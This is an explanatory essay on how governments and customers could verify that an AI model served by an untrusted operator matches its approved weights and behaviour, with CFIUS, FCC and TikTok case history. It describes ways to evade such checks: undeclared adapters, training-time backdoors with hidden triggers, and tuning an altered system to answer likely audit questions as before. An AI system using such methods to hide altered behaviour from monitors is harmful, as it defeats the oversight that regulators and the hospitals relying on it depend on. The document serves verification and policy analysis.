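# Verifying that an AI system operated by an untrusted party behaves as claimed

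## What must be verified, and what an adversarial operator can change

The *operator* of an AI system runs it and makes claims about what it is. Verifying the system means establishing that those claims are true from evidence other than the operator's word. The *verifier*, who checks the claims, may be a government, a monitor that the government accepts, or a customer. Many checks assume an operator who makes mistakes but does not try to defeat the check. An *adversarial operator* will actively try to make a false claim pass.

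Governments faced this problem before AI. They sometimes let a company they distrust run a sensitive system if it deposits its code or opens it to inspection, keeps data inside the country, and accepts an outside monitor who reports on its compliance. These conditions don't fit an AI model well, because much of its behaviour comes from its *weights*, the learned numbers that define the model together with its architecture. An inspector cannot read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

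In a hypothetical case, a foreign-owned company serves hospitals a 70-billion-weight model that summarises patient records and suggests doses. The company entered the market by buying a US hospital-software firm, and the government allowed the purchase in return for three promises. The company promised to serve the hospitals the weights that the government approved, to do no undeclared *fine-tuning* (further training that changes a finished model's weights or adds a small set of new ones), and to treat every customer the same.

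### Three claims

Each promise depends on a different kind of claim. The *weights claim* is that the file on the company's servers contains the same numbers the government approved.

The *training claim* is about that file's history. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for signed training records, divides this history into the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training scripts, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the run's logs.

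The *behaviour claim* is that the system in use answers the hospitals as it answered the people who tested it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives examples of what a regulator might want to check here, including that the model on offer passed its evaluation and that safeguards against particular uses were in place. The claim also covers equal treatment of the hospitals, because a test run through one account is evidence for the other hospitals only if they reach the same system.

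### Hashes and commitments

Hashing makes the claim about the weights exact. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash or digest, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a digest of 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins with 185f8db3. The hospital model fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but its digest is also 64 characters long, and changing one weight would produce an unrelated digest.

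A digest published in advance is a *commitment*. If the government records the digest on the day of approval and an inspector hashes the company's file six months later, the two digests will differ if the file has changed, and the company never has to publish the weights. An outsider could discover a short secret, such as a one-line hidden instruction, by hashing likely candidates until one matched. To prevent this, the company attaches a long random number to the secret before hashing and reveals the number only when it opens the commitment.

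Software publishers already use a similar procedure. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the publisher hashes the file and signs the digest, and the recipient repeats the hash and checks the signature. The comparison is only as safe as the channel that supplied the expected digest, as *Caleta* (2026) notes about its own checks on locally run models. If the company itself tells the inspector which digest to expect, a match proves little.

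Hashing also cannot show that the file on the disk is the one used to answer the doctors. Checking that requires other tools, such as remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it has loaded. Operators also compress weights before running them, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on the original weights does not establish which compressed file a user should accept. Signing the compressed file as well would prove who issued it, but a dishonest issuer could have tampered with the file before signing it.

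### Why one claim does not settle the next

If the digests match and the inspector is sure the servers load that file, nobody has altered the weights since approval, but someone may have tampered with the model before then. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. The resulting file has a correct hash and valid paperwork. With ordinary software, an inspector could rebuild the program from its source and compare the two files byte for byte. This does not normally work for a trained model, because chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and the differences compound over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same recipe end in different weights, so a mismatch after retraining is not evidence of tampering.

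An operator can also fine-tune a model without changing the approved file. One common method trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which the server applies on top of the original weights. The digest of the 140-gigabyte file is still correct, even though the responses come from the modified model.

Even a complete and honest training history would not establish whether the system behaves as claimed, because the weights are only part of what produces an answer. Everything else that shapes the answer is the *deployment stack*, which includes hidden instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, retrieved documents, the settings that control how the model picks each word, and the routing that decides which model or server handles a request. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) also includes tools, serving software and hardware.

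A single line in a system prompt can change how an AI system behaves. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had added the line, and that the company removed it after users complained. Users could see the line because xAI leaves Grok's system prompts open to view. That May, according to VentureBeat, xAI disclosed another unauthorized prompt change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An operator that keeps its prompts secret could make a similar edit to the hospital system, for instance to favour one supplier's drugs, and every hash of the weights would still match.

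The software that runs a model also affects its behavior. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on a reference implementation and on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and had the model always choose its most probable next word. One 7-billion-parameter model answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on the reference implementation, but only 61.9% on the engine where it did worst. Its susceptibility to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Some of this variation comes from different default settings and some from rounding, which can change one word early in an answer and thereby change the words that follow. These were the most extreme results, and a 30-billion-parameter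 model's score on the same mathematics problems varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Scores also vary among commercial services. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that the best scored 9.5 points higher than the worst on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. An outside verifier who sees such a gap cannot tell whether it comes from a different engine, compression or a different model.

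Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes that an operator commit to the number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as the weights. That would tie the tested system to the served one much more closely, but faults could remain on inputs that nobody tested. If a model misbehaves on one question in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen test questions have about a 99% chance of missing the fault, since (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. An adversarial operator can also make the fault depend on a phrase or a patient number that no tester would think to enter, and then a larger random sample hardly helps.

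Verifying equal treatment raises the same sampling problem, except that the verifier samples customers instead of questions. *Referential Security* notes that one public name can lead to different configurations depending on the user, the region or the account tier. *CertClaim* (2026), which concerns coding services, considers a dishonest provider that may substitute another model in only a fraction of sessions and may adapt to the auditor. If the company serves 40 hospitals and treats one differently, a verifier who tests only through its own account has no chance of seeing that hospital's traffic, while one who inspects the traffic of ten hospitals chosen at random has a one-in-four chance of including it.

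### What different operators would pay to deceive

How strong a check must be depends on the operator being checked. Let *s* be what the operator gains by breaking a promise, *d* the cost of hiding the breach from the check, *p* the probability that the breach is discovered anyway, and *F* the operator's loss if it is. The operator can expect to gain from deception when *s* > *d* + *pF*.

A careless operator does not set out to deceive, but breaks its promises through routine maintenance. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, all without changing the model's name. To see how often such a service changes, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026. They recorded the label that OpenAI attached to each answer to identify its backend configuration, collecting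 69,600 in total. The most stable name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different labels, and the least stable returned 223. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the label covers, so the counts are evidence that the configuration changed, but not that the answers did. For a careless operator, regular honest measurement and good records provide much of the verification needed.

For a cost-cutting operator, *s* is the money saved. At 16 bits per weight, the hospital model needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each; at 4 bits, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one. Song lists other ways to save money: using a smaller or older model under heavy load, skipping layers, shortening the patient history, reducing the computation used for reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. The clearest evidence that operators do this comes from resellers. In *Real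 Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to crafted questions with those of known models. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The drop in accuracy does not identify the model behind the endpoint, and a fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence, but a hospital that bought such a service would have had a much worse system than the one it paid for.

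This operator stops cheating when the expected cost exceeds the gain. Suppose compression saves the hospital company $1 million a year, evading the check costs $100,000, and exposure would cost $5 million. Cheating is then profitable at a 10% chance of discovery, where its expected cost is $600,000, but not at 30%, where it is $1.6 million.

An operator directed by a hostile state may benefit in ways other than profit, by obtaining patient records, a way to disrupt hospitals in a crisis, or influence over what doctors read. It can run the approved model at full cost, lose money for years, and alter a handful of answers. Song explicitly says that the proposed proofs don't protect against small changes to the output once the operator has run the full computation. Such an operator can also afford the concealed update that *Referential Security* describes, in which a provider changes the system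 and then tunes it to give the old answers to the questions a verifier will probably ask. The penalty *F* is also a weak deterrent if it falls on a subsidiary that the state is willing to lose.

The verifier may not know which of these operators it faces. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a Chinese-made patient monitor whose built-in software sent patient data to a fixed internet address registered to a university. The software could also fetch files from that address and overwrite its own programs without recording what had changed. The manufacturer supplied two patched versions, but the later one still contained the function. The security firm Claroty, in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, judged the function to be most likely an insecure design and not a hidden backdoor.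 The hospital's exposure is much the same either way, which is a reason to base conditions on what an operator can do and not wait for proof of what it intends.

### The instruments governments already use

In the United States, such conditions often come from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury. It reviews foreign acquisitions of US businesses, certain smaller investments and certain property deals for risks to national security. A review lasts up to 45 days, and an investigation can add up to 45 more. If a risk remains, the committee can refer the case to the President, who may block the deal or order a sale. CFIUS has authority over transactions and does not license products. The hospital company comes before it because it bought a US firm.

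A *mitigation agreement* is a binding set of conditions under which a risky investment may go ahead, as an alternative to clearing it outright or prohibiting it. In many US cases it is called a "national security agreement", but GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, also lists letters of assurance, orders and conditions as mitigation agreements. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, the committee adopted mitigation measures for 25 of that year's notices, about 12%. Before adopting such measures, CFIUS must determine that other laws do not suffice, that the measures will resolve the risk, and that they are reasonably calculated to be effective and to allow verification and monitoring. Verification is the difficult requirement in the hospital company's case, because a ban on undeclared fine-tuning is a sound condition only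 if somebody can find out whether the company has complied.

Three instruments recur in these arrangements, and all three figured in the dispute over the video app TikTok. *Code escrow* is the deposit of source code with a neutral holder, for inspection or release under agreed conditions. It lets the customer maintain the software if the supplier fails or withdraws, and lets an inspector study a copy that the supplier cannot secretly edit. It does not establish that the deposited code is the code in use. Establishing that requires showing binary equivalence, meaning that building the inspected source produces the program in use. An escrow agent could just as easily hold the 70 billion weights, but someone would still have to show that those are the weights in use.

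A *third-party monitor* is an outside firm, accepted by the government, that reports on a company's compliance. Monitors give the government technical staff and a regular presence that its own agencies may lack. The company usually pays the monitor, so independence is a standing concern, and CFIUS's 2025 conditions include a requirement that companies prevent or disclose monitors' conflicts of interest. A monitor also sees only what its access and tools allow. A monitor who works in the company's office but can't examine a running model could report accurately on staff training and visitor logs while the company used an undeclared adapter to answer doctors' questions.

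*Data localization* requires a company to store and handle data within a given country or facility. It is meant to keep the data within reach of local courts and inspectors, and out of reach of the foreign owner's staff and government. The 2025 conditions include keeping certain facilities and equipment only in the United States, and giving the government notice and a chance to object before data moves to a new location. This addresses a real danger for patient records, but it doesn't limit what the model does with a record it has read or prevent a server in the United States from running altered weights.

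## How foreign-investment agreements are monitored and enforced

At the end of 2025, CFIUS agencies were monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions, eight fewer than a year earlier. CFIUS reports that they made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. It does not publish a count of the breaches its agencies found. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, concludes that some visits found non-compliance but that CFIUS apparently imposed no penalties that year. CFIUS's two formal findings of non-compliance concerned companies that had failed to make a mandatory filing.

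By law, CFIUS must keep confidential what companies tell it, including the fact that they filed. Its annual report does not name the companies involved, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the 234 agreements covers an AI developer.

### What the agreements require

CFIUS describes the conditions it adopted in 2025 as "specific and verifiable". Besides the rules on data storage, US facilities and monitors' conflicts of interest, they include:

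- limits on sharing intellectual property, trade secrets and technical information, and on communication between the US business and its foreign investor
- separate computer networks, access to sensitive systems for authorised people only, and a review of outside contracts before a contractor gets access
- a government-approved security officer, director or board observer, and a security committee, proxy agreement or voting trust to limit the owner's influence
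- restrictions on who may hold certain posts, and advance notice and approval of visits by foreign nationals
- government approval before the foreign owner increases its stake or its rights
- guaranteed supply to the government for a set period, consultation before certain business decisions, rules for handling government contracts, and approved vendors for certain products
- the sale or abandonment of all or part of the US business

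Some of these are much easier to check than others. Company records show who sits on the board, and an engineer can test whether two networks are separate, but an employee can break a ban on talking to the investor with a phone call that leaves no trace in the company's files. None of the listed examples restricts how software behaves, as the hospital company's promise does.

Much of the monitoring relies on information from the company. Companies send periodic reports, answer questions, train their staff and must report actual or suspected violations. GAO reviewed a sample of 19 agreements, which it did not treat as representative. Of these, 17 required the company to hire compliance staff who met set criteria, 16 gave the government a right to enter and inspect, 11 required specific written policies, and 8 required an outside auditor or monitor.

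On a site visit, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and systems, and check who has access to rooms and computers. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. Under Treasury's guidance, they coordinate with the company beforehand and draw up an agenda. This helps make the right people and records available, but an operator that knows the date can prepare for the visit. The hospital company could remove an undeclared adapter before the visit and restore it afterward.

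### How often anyone visits

Forty visits a year, spread evenly over 234 agreements, would reach each company about once every six years, but the actual visits are less evenly spread. Treasury officials told GAO that a complicated agreement may need several visits a year, while a simple one may need few or none. They also said that visits should generally happen at least annually, but for many agreements Treasury made only about one every three years. The Defense Department wanted one or two visits a year for each case but did not have enough staff.

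Caseloads explain much of the shortfall. The number of active agreements roughly quadrupled between 2012 and 2022, to almost 230. Defense officials aimed to give each case officer no more than 15 agreements, but at the time of GAO's audit each had about 27. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in its own field because it lacked staff. Treasury has since expanded its whole CFIUS programme, from 88 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Doubts about capacity remained, and in August 2025 a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) asked GAO to examine how effective compliance monitoring is.

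CFIUS site visits fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2024 figure was unusually high. Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025) reports 43 visits in 2023, and MLex calculates an average of 39 for the last five years, excluding 2024. Lapses in government funding also disrupted work in 2025, suspending CFIUS's deadlines for more than 120 days in total, and member agencies worked through what the committee calls "considerable staffing shortages".

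### The turn against open-ended obligations

The White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), issued on 21 February, directed the government to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. It said agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can complete within a specific time, rather than "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations".

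The complaint about expense has some basis. The law firm Cooley, writing on behalf of start-ups in *As CFIUS Announces Significant Penalties, Companies and Investors Confront a Shift* (2024), said compliance can cost $1 million or more a year where an agreement requires a monitor or auditor. Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex that some very old agreements address risks that have faded or that other authorities now handle. Costello said the administration prefers remedies that leave little to monitor afterwards, such as selling a high-risk business unit.

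So far the stock of agreements has barely changed. CFIUS ended 23 in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024.

A completed action, such as selling a stake by a deadline, is also easier to verify than a continuing promise. A promise not to fine-tune a model secretly has no completion date, and the hospital company could pass a final inspection on Friday and load different weights on Monday. Under the new policy, the government would have to replace such a promise with a structural measure, such as putting the servers under someone else's control, or refuse the deal. Refusal seems more likely for Chinese investors, since the memorandum directs agencies to use CFIUS and other legal powers to restrict them in technology, healthcare and other sectors. For other investors, it eases restrictions in proportion to their "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries, so it is important to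 verify the investor's ties as well as the company's later conduct.

### The published penalties

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) imposed only two penalties from its creation in 1975 through 2022, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement*. It has now published eight penalties for breaches of mitigation terms, totaling about $89.5 million.

| Year resolved | Penalty | What went wrong | Discovery and timing |
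|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | A company repeatedly breached a 2016 agreement, failing to set up security policies and to send adequate reports | CFIUS does not describe the discovery, but the poor reports came to the government itself |
| 2019 | $750,000 | A company failed to restrict and adequately monitor access to protected data | Not described; the order it broke dated from 2018 |
| 2023 | $100,000 | A small company missed the deadline for ending its foreign owner's stake | The company did not give timely notice that it would miss the date |
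| 2023 | $200,000 | Another company missed the same kind of deadline | Again, no timely notice |
| 2023 | $990,000 | A company twice failed to keep a statement of its foreign ownership on its website | The company did not report itself; CFIUS gives no dates |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left the security oversight posts empty | Not described; CFIUS gave notice of the penalty and settled the case within the year |
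| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly | Breaches from August 2020 to June 2021; notice of penalty in 2023 |
| 2024 | $18 million | Several parties failed to ensure the transfer of sensitive assets to a protected subsidiary when a deal closed | Not described |

CFIUS imposed a ninth penalty, of $1.25 million, for false statements made to obtain approval. A foreign buyer had misrepresented where its money came from, and the filing contained forged documents and signatures. CFIUS discovered this through its own investigation during the review and rejected the filing, and the parties abandoned the deal. This is the clearest published example of the committee catching someone who was trying to deceive it, and it happened while the buyer still needed the government's approval.

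T-Mobile's case is the largest and best documented. Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls the company, which signed its agreement in 2018 in connection with its $23 billion purchase of Sprint. CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile's late reports of unauthorised access to data delayed its investigation and that the violations harmed national security. T-Mobile disputed part of this. It told reporters that technical problems while it was combining the two companies had affected information from a small number of law-enforcement requests, that the data never left the law-enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner" (Insurance Journal, 2024). Both accounts suggest that CFIUS learned at least part of what happened from T-Mobile. Officials announced the penalty, about 0.25% of Sprint's purchase price, in August 2024, four years after the unauthorised access began.

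Enforcement delays can arise partly inside the government. All CFIUS members must agree before the committee imposes a penalty, and in 2024 GAO found that it had no documented process for reaching that agreement. Officials said the lack of a process had strained their resources and delayed responses to violations. Treasury accepted GAO's recommendation to document one.

### How breaches come to light

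None of the eight descriptions attributes the discovery of a violation to a site visit or a third-party monitor. Either may still have uncovered some, since CFIUS rarely explains how a case began. Costello told MLex that most violations are self-reported and that the government is often forgiving of first-time offenders.

The rules encourage self-reporting. CFIUS considers whether the company reported the breach itself, whether it tried to conceal it, and how long it knew before the committee did when setting a penalty. In lesser cases, agencies can send a letter recording the violation without imposing a fine. They have sent such letters for some breaches that sound serious, including a transfer of assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons and a failure to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. CFIUS says it generally reserves them for first, inadvertent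 and limited violations with little potential for harm.

Leniency for companies that report their own breaches is reasonable for a company that has made a mistake and wants to stay on good terms with the government, but it does little to expose the operators that are best at hiding breaches. Suppose a company expects a $1 million penalty if it reports a breach and $10 million if the government finds the breach first. On cost alone, reporting makes sense once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. An operator that can hide the breach well enough to cut that chance to 2% expects to lose only $200,000 by keeping quiet.

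Under the rules GAO described, the maximum penalty for a breach was $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. CFIUS has since raised its maximum penalties, but larger fines deter little while breaches remain unlikely to be discovered.

The published cases mostly concern breaches that are easy to see, such as a missed deadline, an empty board seat or a missing notice on a website. The two data-access cases required more technical evidence. None of the published cases involves a company that secretly changed a product after the government approved it, so there is no published example of monitors detecting the kind of breach that matters most for an AI model.

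The number of penalties does not measure compliance either. Two discovered breaches could be the only two that occurred, or two of ten. A year without penalties, such as 2025, might reflect good behaviour, lenient decisions, unfinished investigations or successful concealment. The list of detected cases may also be incomplete. CFIUS counted four penalties for broken agreements in 2024 but has described only three. Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024) also reports four for 2023, when CFIUS's list shows three, although the fourth may be T-Mobile, which received its notice that year. Treasury officials told GAO that they may delay publication to protect the parties' confidentiality. They also said that they struggle to count violations, because agencies keep records differently and one reported violation can turn out to be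 several or none.

### Who chooses and pays the monitor

GAO distinguishes two kinds of outside firm. An auditor checks whether a company complied during a defined period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the government. In both cases the company nominates the firm, signs the contract and pays the bill. The agencies can examine the nominee's qualifications, approve or reject it, and comment on its work plan.

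The government's veto keeps out obviously unsuitable firms, but the hospital company is still the monitor's client. A monitor that earns a large annual fee from the company has reason to avoid a confrontation that might end the contract, and to describe doubtful findings as minor. However, a firm that wants to monitor other companies needs the same agencies to approve it again, and having overlooked a breach would hurt its chances. This incentive to report breaches is weakest when they are unlikely to be discovered.

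Who can dismiss a monitor matters as much as who appoints it. Neither GAO nor CFIUS sets out a general rule on dismissal, so the terms depend on the individual agreement and contract, which are normally confidential. If the company can freely end the monitor's contract, the government's initial approval of the monitor gives little protection. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring the government's consent to a dismissal, or by having the company pay into an account from which the government pays the monitor.

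The $8.5 million case shows the risk of letting owners remove their overseers. The company's agreement gave compliance duties to a security director and to a government security committee of the board. When the majority shareholders removed every independent director, the security director's post fell vacant and the committee stopped functioning. CFIUS could penalise this because the vacancies themselves breached the agreement. It would find it harder to penalise owners who left a monitor in place but gave it less time, fewer records or a less experienced contact.

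Government staff have no such client. Treasury officials told GAO that hiring more of them would reduce CFIUS's reliance on third-party monitors, and Defense officials replied that the whole committee should decide whether to make that change. Each Defense officer is already responsible for 27 agreements, so replacing monitors who are continuously involved with one company would take many more people.

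### When regulators stop relying on monitoring

If CFIUS doubts that any conditions will work, it can decline to offer them. In 2025, parties abandoned seven transactions after the committee told them it could not find measures to resolve the risk, or after they rejected the measures it proposed.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses telecommunications carriers, has revoked the authority of companies already operating under an agreement. China Telecom (Americas), the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, signed a letter of assurances with US security agencies in 2007, promising to protect its US customer records. In 2020 the agencies asked the FCC to revoke the company's authority to operate, alleging among other things that it had made inaccurate statements about where it kept those records. The FCC did so in 2021. In 2022 it also revoked the authority of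 Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, which also had a Chinese state owner and had signed a letter of assurances in 2009.

The FCC considered stricter conditions but decided they would not work. Conditions depend on the company complying and reporting honestly, and the FCC no longer trusted these carriers to do so. It also concluded that the government could not reliably detect evasion if the Chinese state was helping to hide it. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the China Telecom revocation in December 2022 and the Pacific Networks revocation in August 2023.

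T-Mobile had also failed to protect sensitive data, but it paid a fine and kept operating under its agreement. CFIUS judged that it could work with T-Mobile to improve compliance, whereas the FCC had concluded that the Chinese carriers' owners could direct them to deceive the FCC. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) records that the government later rejected TikTok's proposed agreement for similar reasons. The government doubted the companies' good faith and had too little visibility and staff to monitor compliance. More frequent visits would have resolved the FCC's objection only if inspectors could also detect what a state was helping the company hide.

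## TikTok: the court record on code review, hosting and independent monitors

TikTok is a video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its creator, the Chinese company ByteDance, bought the similar app Musical.ly in November 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok the next year. CFIUS sent ByteDance its first questionnaire about the purchase in October 2019. In August 2020 the committee judged ByteDance's offers insufficient and referred the matter to the President, who ordered the company to give up TikTok's US business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and both sides then asked for a pause in the case while they negotiated a mitigation agreement.

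ByteDance submitted its last proposal on 23 August 2022. On 6 March 2023 the government told the company that the terms did not resolve the risk and that only a sale would. Congress wrote that demand into law in April 2024, and ByteDance sued. The lawsuit made much of the argument public, because CFIUS's confidentiality rules had stopped applying once the committee referred the case to the President.

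The *Joint Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court contains sworn statements from both sides. David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained why the government rejected the proposed agreement. Christopher Simkins, who once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and later co-founded a cybersecurity company, replied for TikTok. Simkins assumed that ByteDance posed a high threat and asked only whether the agreement would contain that threat if everyone followed it as written. The government had blacked out the classified passages in Newman's statement, including several whole paragraphs on monitoring, so neither Simkins nor the public could read them.

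### The August 2022 proposal

Under the proposed agreement, ByteDance would have kept ownership of TikTok and continued developing its software, while others ran the app in the United States. Nobody signed the agreement, which went further than the measures ByteDance began voluntarily under the name "Project Texas".

A subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would have run the American platform day to day. The US government would have approved its senior managers and its three directors, none of whom could have ties to ByteDance. According to Simkins, the directors would have owed their legal duty to the US government. But TikTok's US company would have owned USDS, and two of that company's five directors would have come from ByteDance.

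Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would have hosted the platform and stored its user data. It would also have stood between ByteDance's engineers and the running app. A change to the software would have passed through four stages:

1. ByteDance sends the new source code to a "transparency center" run by Oracle, along with a list of the software components it contains.
2. Oracle inspects the change before any of it reaches the American platform, and a separate inspector checks that Oracle and USDS did the review properly.
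3. Oracle and USDS run the built program in a secure environment to test its behaviour, then deploy it from Oracle's cloud. ByteDance takes no part in the deployment.
4. Oracle and USDS monitor the program's network traffic, and Oracle blocks any unexpected connection to ByteDance.

These stages try to solve the problem of binary equivalence by giving Oracle control of the path from inspected code to running program.

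Five outside firms would have had a share in the checking:

| Firm | Task |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Host the platform and the data, inspect the code, and report regularly to the government |
| Source Code Inspector | Check the code review carried out by Oracle and USDS |
| Third-Party Monitor | Watch compliance continuously and act as a main contact for the government |
| Third-Party Auditor | Audit TikTok and USDS when the government asks |
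| Cybersecurity Auditor | Test the code review, the deployment and the protection of data |

ByteDance and TikTok would have paid for all of this. The agreement allowed one day to report an actual or suspected violation to the government.

The proposal sorted user data into three classes. "Protected" data, such as names, passwords and viewing behaviour, would stay in Oracle's US cloud, and USDS would delete it within 18 months. ByteDance could see it only under written "limited access protocols", for purposes such as legal compliance and emergencies. ByteDance could freely receive "public" data, such as posted videos, and "excepted" data, which included certain business statistics and scrambled identifiers needed to route users to the American platform.

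Finally, the government could order a "temporary stop" of the app in the United States for certain violations. TikTok called this power a "kill switch".

### Two billion lines of code

In 2022 ByteDance told the government that TikTok's source code ran to 2 billion lines. Newman compared this with about 50 million for the Windows operating system and 10 million for the video-call program Zoom. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed. Finishing in that time would mean reading about 1.8 million lines a day, which would take about 570 people each reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, with no days off. ByteDance also changes the code regularly, so much of what they had read would be out of date by the end of the third year.

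Simkins called the comparison misleading because the Windows and Zoom figures describe programs on a user's device, whereas the TikTok figure also includes all the code on its servers. ByteDance had told CFIUS that the iPhone and iPad app contained 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of TikTok's total. At the pace Oracle estimated, reviewing the app's code would take about ten days.

Simkins also argued that reviewers normally scan code automatically, compare borrowed open-source components with the public originals, and read only selected parts by hand. After the first review, they need to examine only the changes. The agreement gave Oracle 180 days for that first review, or 11 million lines a day, six times the pace in Oracle's three-year estimate. Simkins considered this feasible and had set up reviews of systems at least as large, including mobile-phone networks.

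The two timetables probably describe different kinds of review. A selective review can find known weaknesses and altered libraries in six months, but an adversarial operator would avoid anything that a scanner recognises. It could disguise a flaw as an ordinary programming mistake and put it in code that nobody was likely to read. The small size of the phone app doesn't help much, because the system that chooses the videos runs on the servers.

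Simkins's better argument was that Oracle would not depend on code review alone. He expected network settings, access controls and traffic logs to protect user data at least as much. If ByteDance hid an instruction to send viewing records to Beijing and every reviewer missed it, Oracle could still stop the transfer by blocking the connection. Blocking connections works less well if the data can leave by an approved one, and it does not stop an instruction that changes which videos people see without sending anything unusual.

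Code review is also limited for systems that learn. The D.C. Circuit describes TikTok's recommendation engine as machine-learning models that score and rank candidate videos. The review was meant to stop an outsider from secretly manipulating the engine after Oracle had installed it. Simkins acknowledged that its purpose was not necessarily to inspect how the algorithm makes its decisions, which depend largely on the videos and on users' behaviour.

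The proposal had USDS train the engine inside Oracle's US cloud, on data that ByteDance could not supply or alter, to control what the engine learned. This would have made the training harder to tamper with, but it would not have shown which content the finished model would promote. The government would face the same problem with the hospital company's weights.

### Permitted and forbidden conduct that look alike

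TikTok employees can promote a video by hand, which the company calls "heating", and viewers cannot tell when they do. Heating has an ordinary commercial use, since popular videos keep people watching and make advertising more valuable. Newman argued that the same feature could spread videos chosen by the Chinese government, and that no amount of code review would show why someone had used it.

The feed itself would not show whether Chinese officials had influenced it either. Newman imagined a foreign adversary invading an American ally, and videos criticising US support for the ally then spreading on TikTok. Viewers would see the same videos whether they spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or because Chinese officials had asked for them through ByteDance.

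Simkins answered that under the agreement heating would leave a record. Each promotion campaign has an identification number, and USDS would have to approve the campaign before its videos reached American users. Oracle and the Third-Party Monitor would compare the promotion software and data with written policies and report any material inconsistency to the USDS board. A council of outside experts on free speech and content moderation would review the policies. The board, Oracle or the government could order an audit at any time.

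Such records would expose a promotion that nobody at USDS had approved, but they would be weaker evidence of bias in the approved ones. If the policy lets staff promote newsworthy videos, and a reviewer picks 20 newsworthy videos that all suit Beijing, every entry in the log complies with the policy. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine many choices together and have some idea of what an unbiased selection would look like.

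Simkins also argued that the government did not need to catch Chinese officials giving an order, because an order could do harm only if somebody carried it out through the app, and the agreement gave USDS or Oracle control over the ways of doing that. This answers Newman's complaint that the monitors could not see ByteDance's communications with Chinese officials well, but it still requires Oracle and USDS to recognise harmful requests that look like normal business. Simkins relied on their independence and expertise for this, while Newman thought that nobody had a way to tell such requests from ordinary ones.

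### What data could leave

The two witnesses disagreed about what the agreement would allow and whether anyone could enforce it. Newman said that protected data, including data about creators, shopping, engineering and business performance, would go to China at regular intervals to help update the code. He said monitors might see a transfer leave Oracle's cloud but could not tell whether it was legitimate or served Chinese intelligence. Simkins replied that the agreement banned ByteDance from having protected data for software development or almost anything else. He said it allowed transfers of excepted data only in narrow categories that needed the government's consent.

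Newman also warned that supposedly anonymous data can identify people. In 2018 researchers used a fitness app's published map of its users' movements to locate military sites. A 2019 study estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Simkins did not dispute this research, but replied that anonymised user data would count as protected and therefore stay in the United States.

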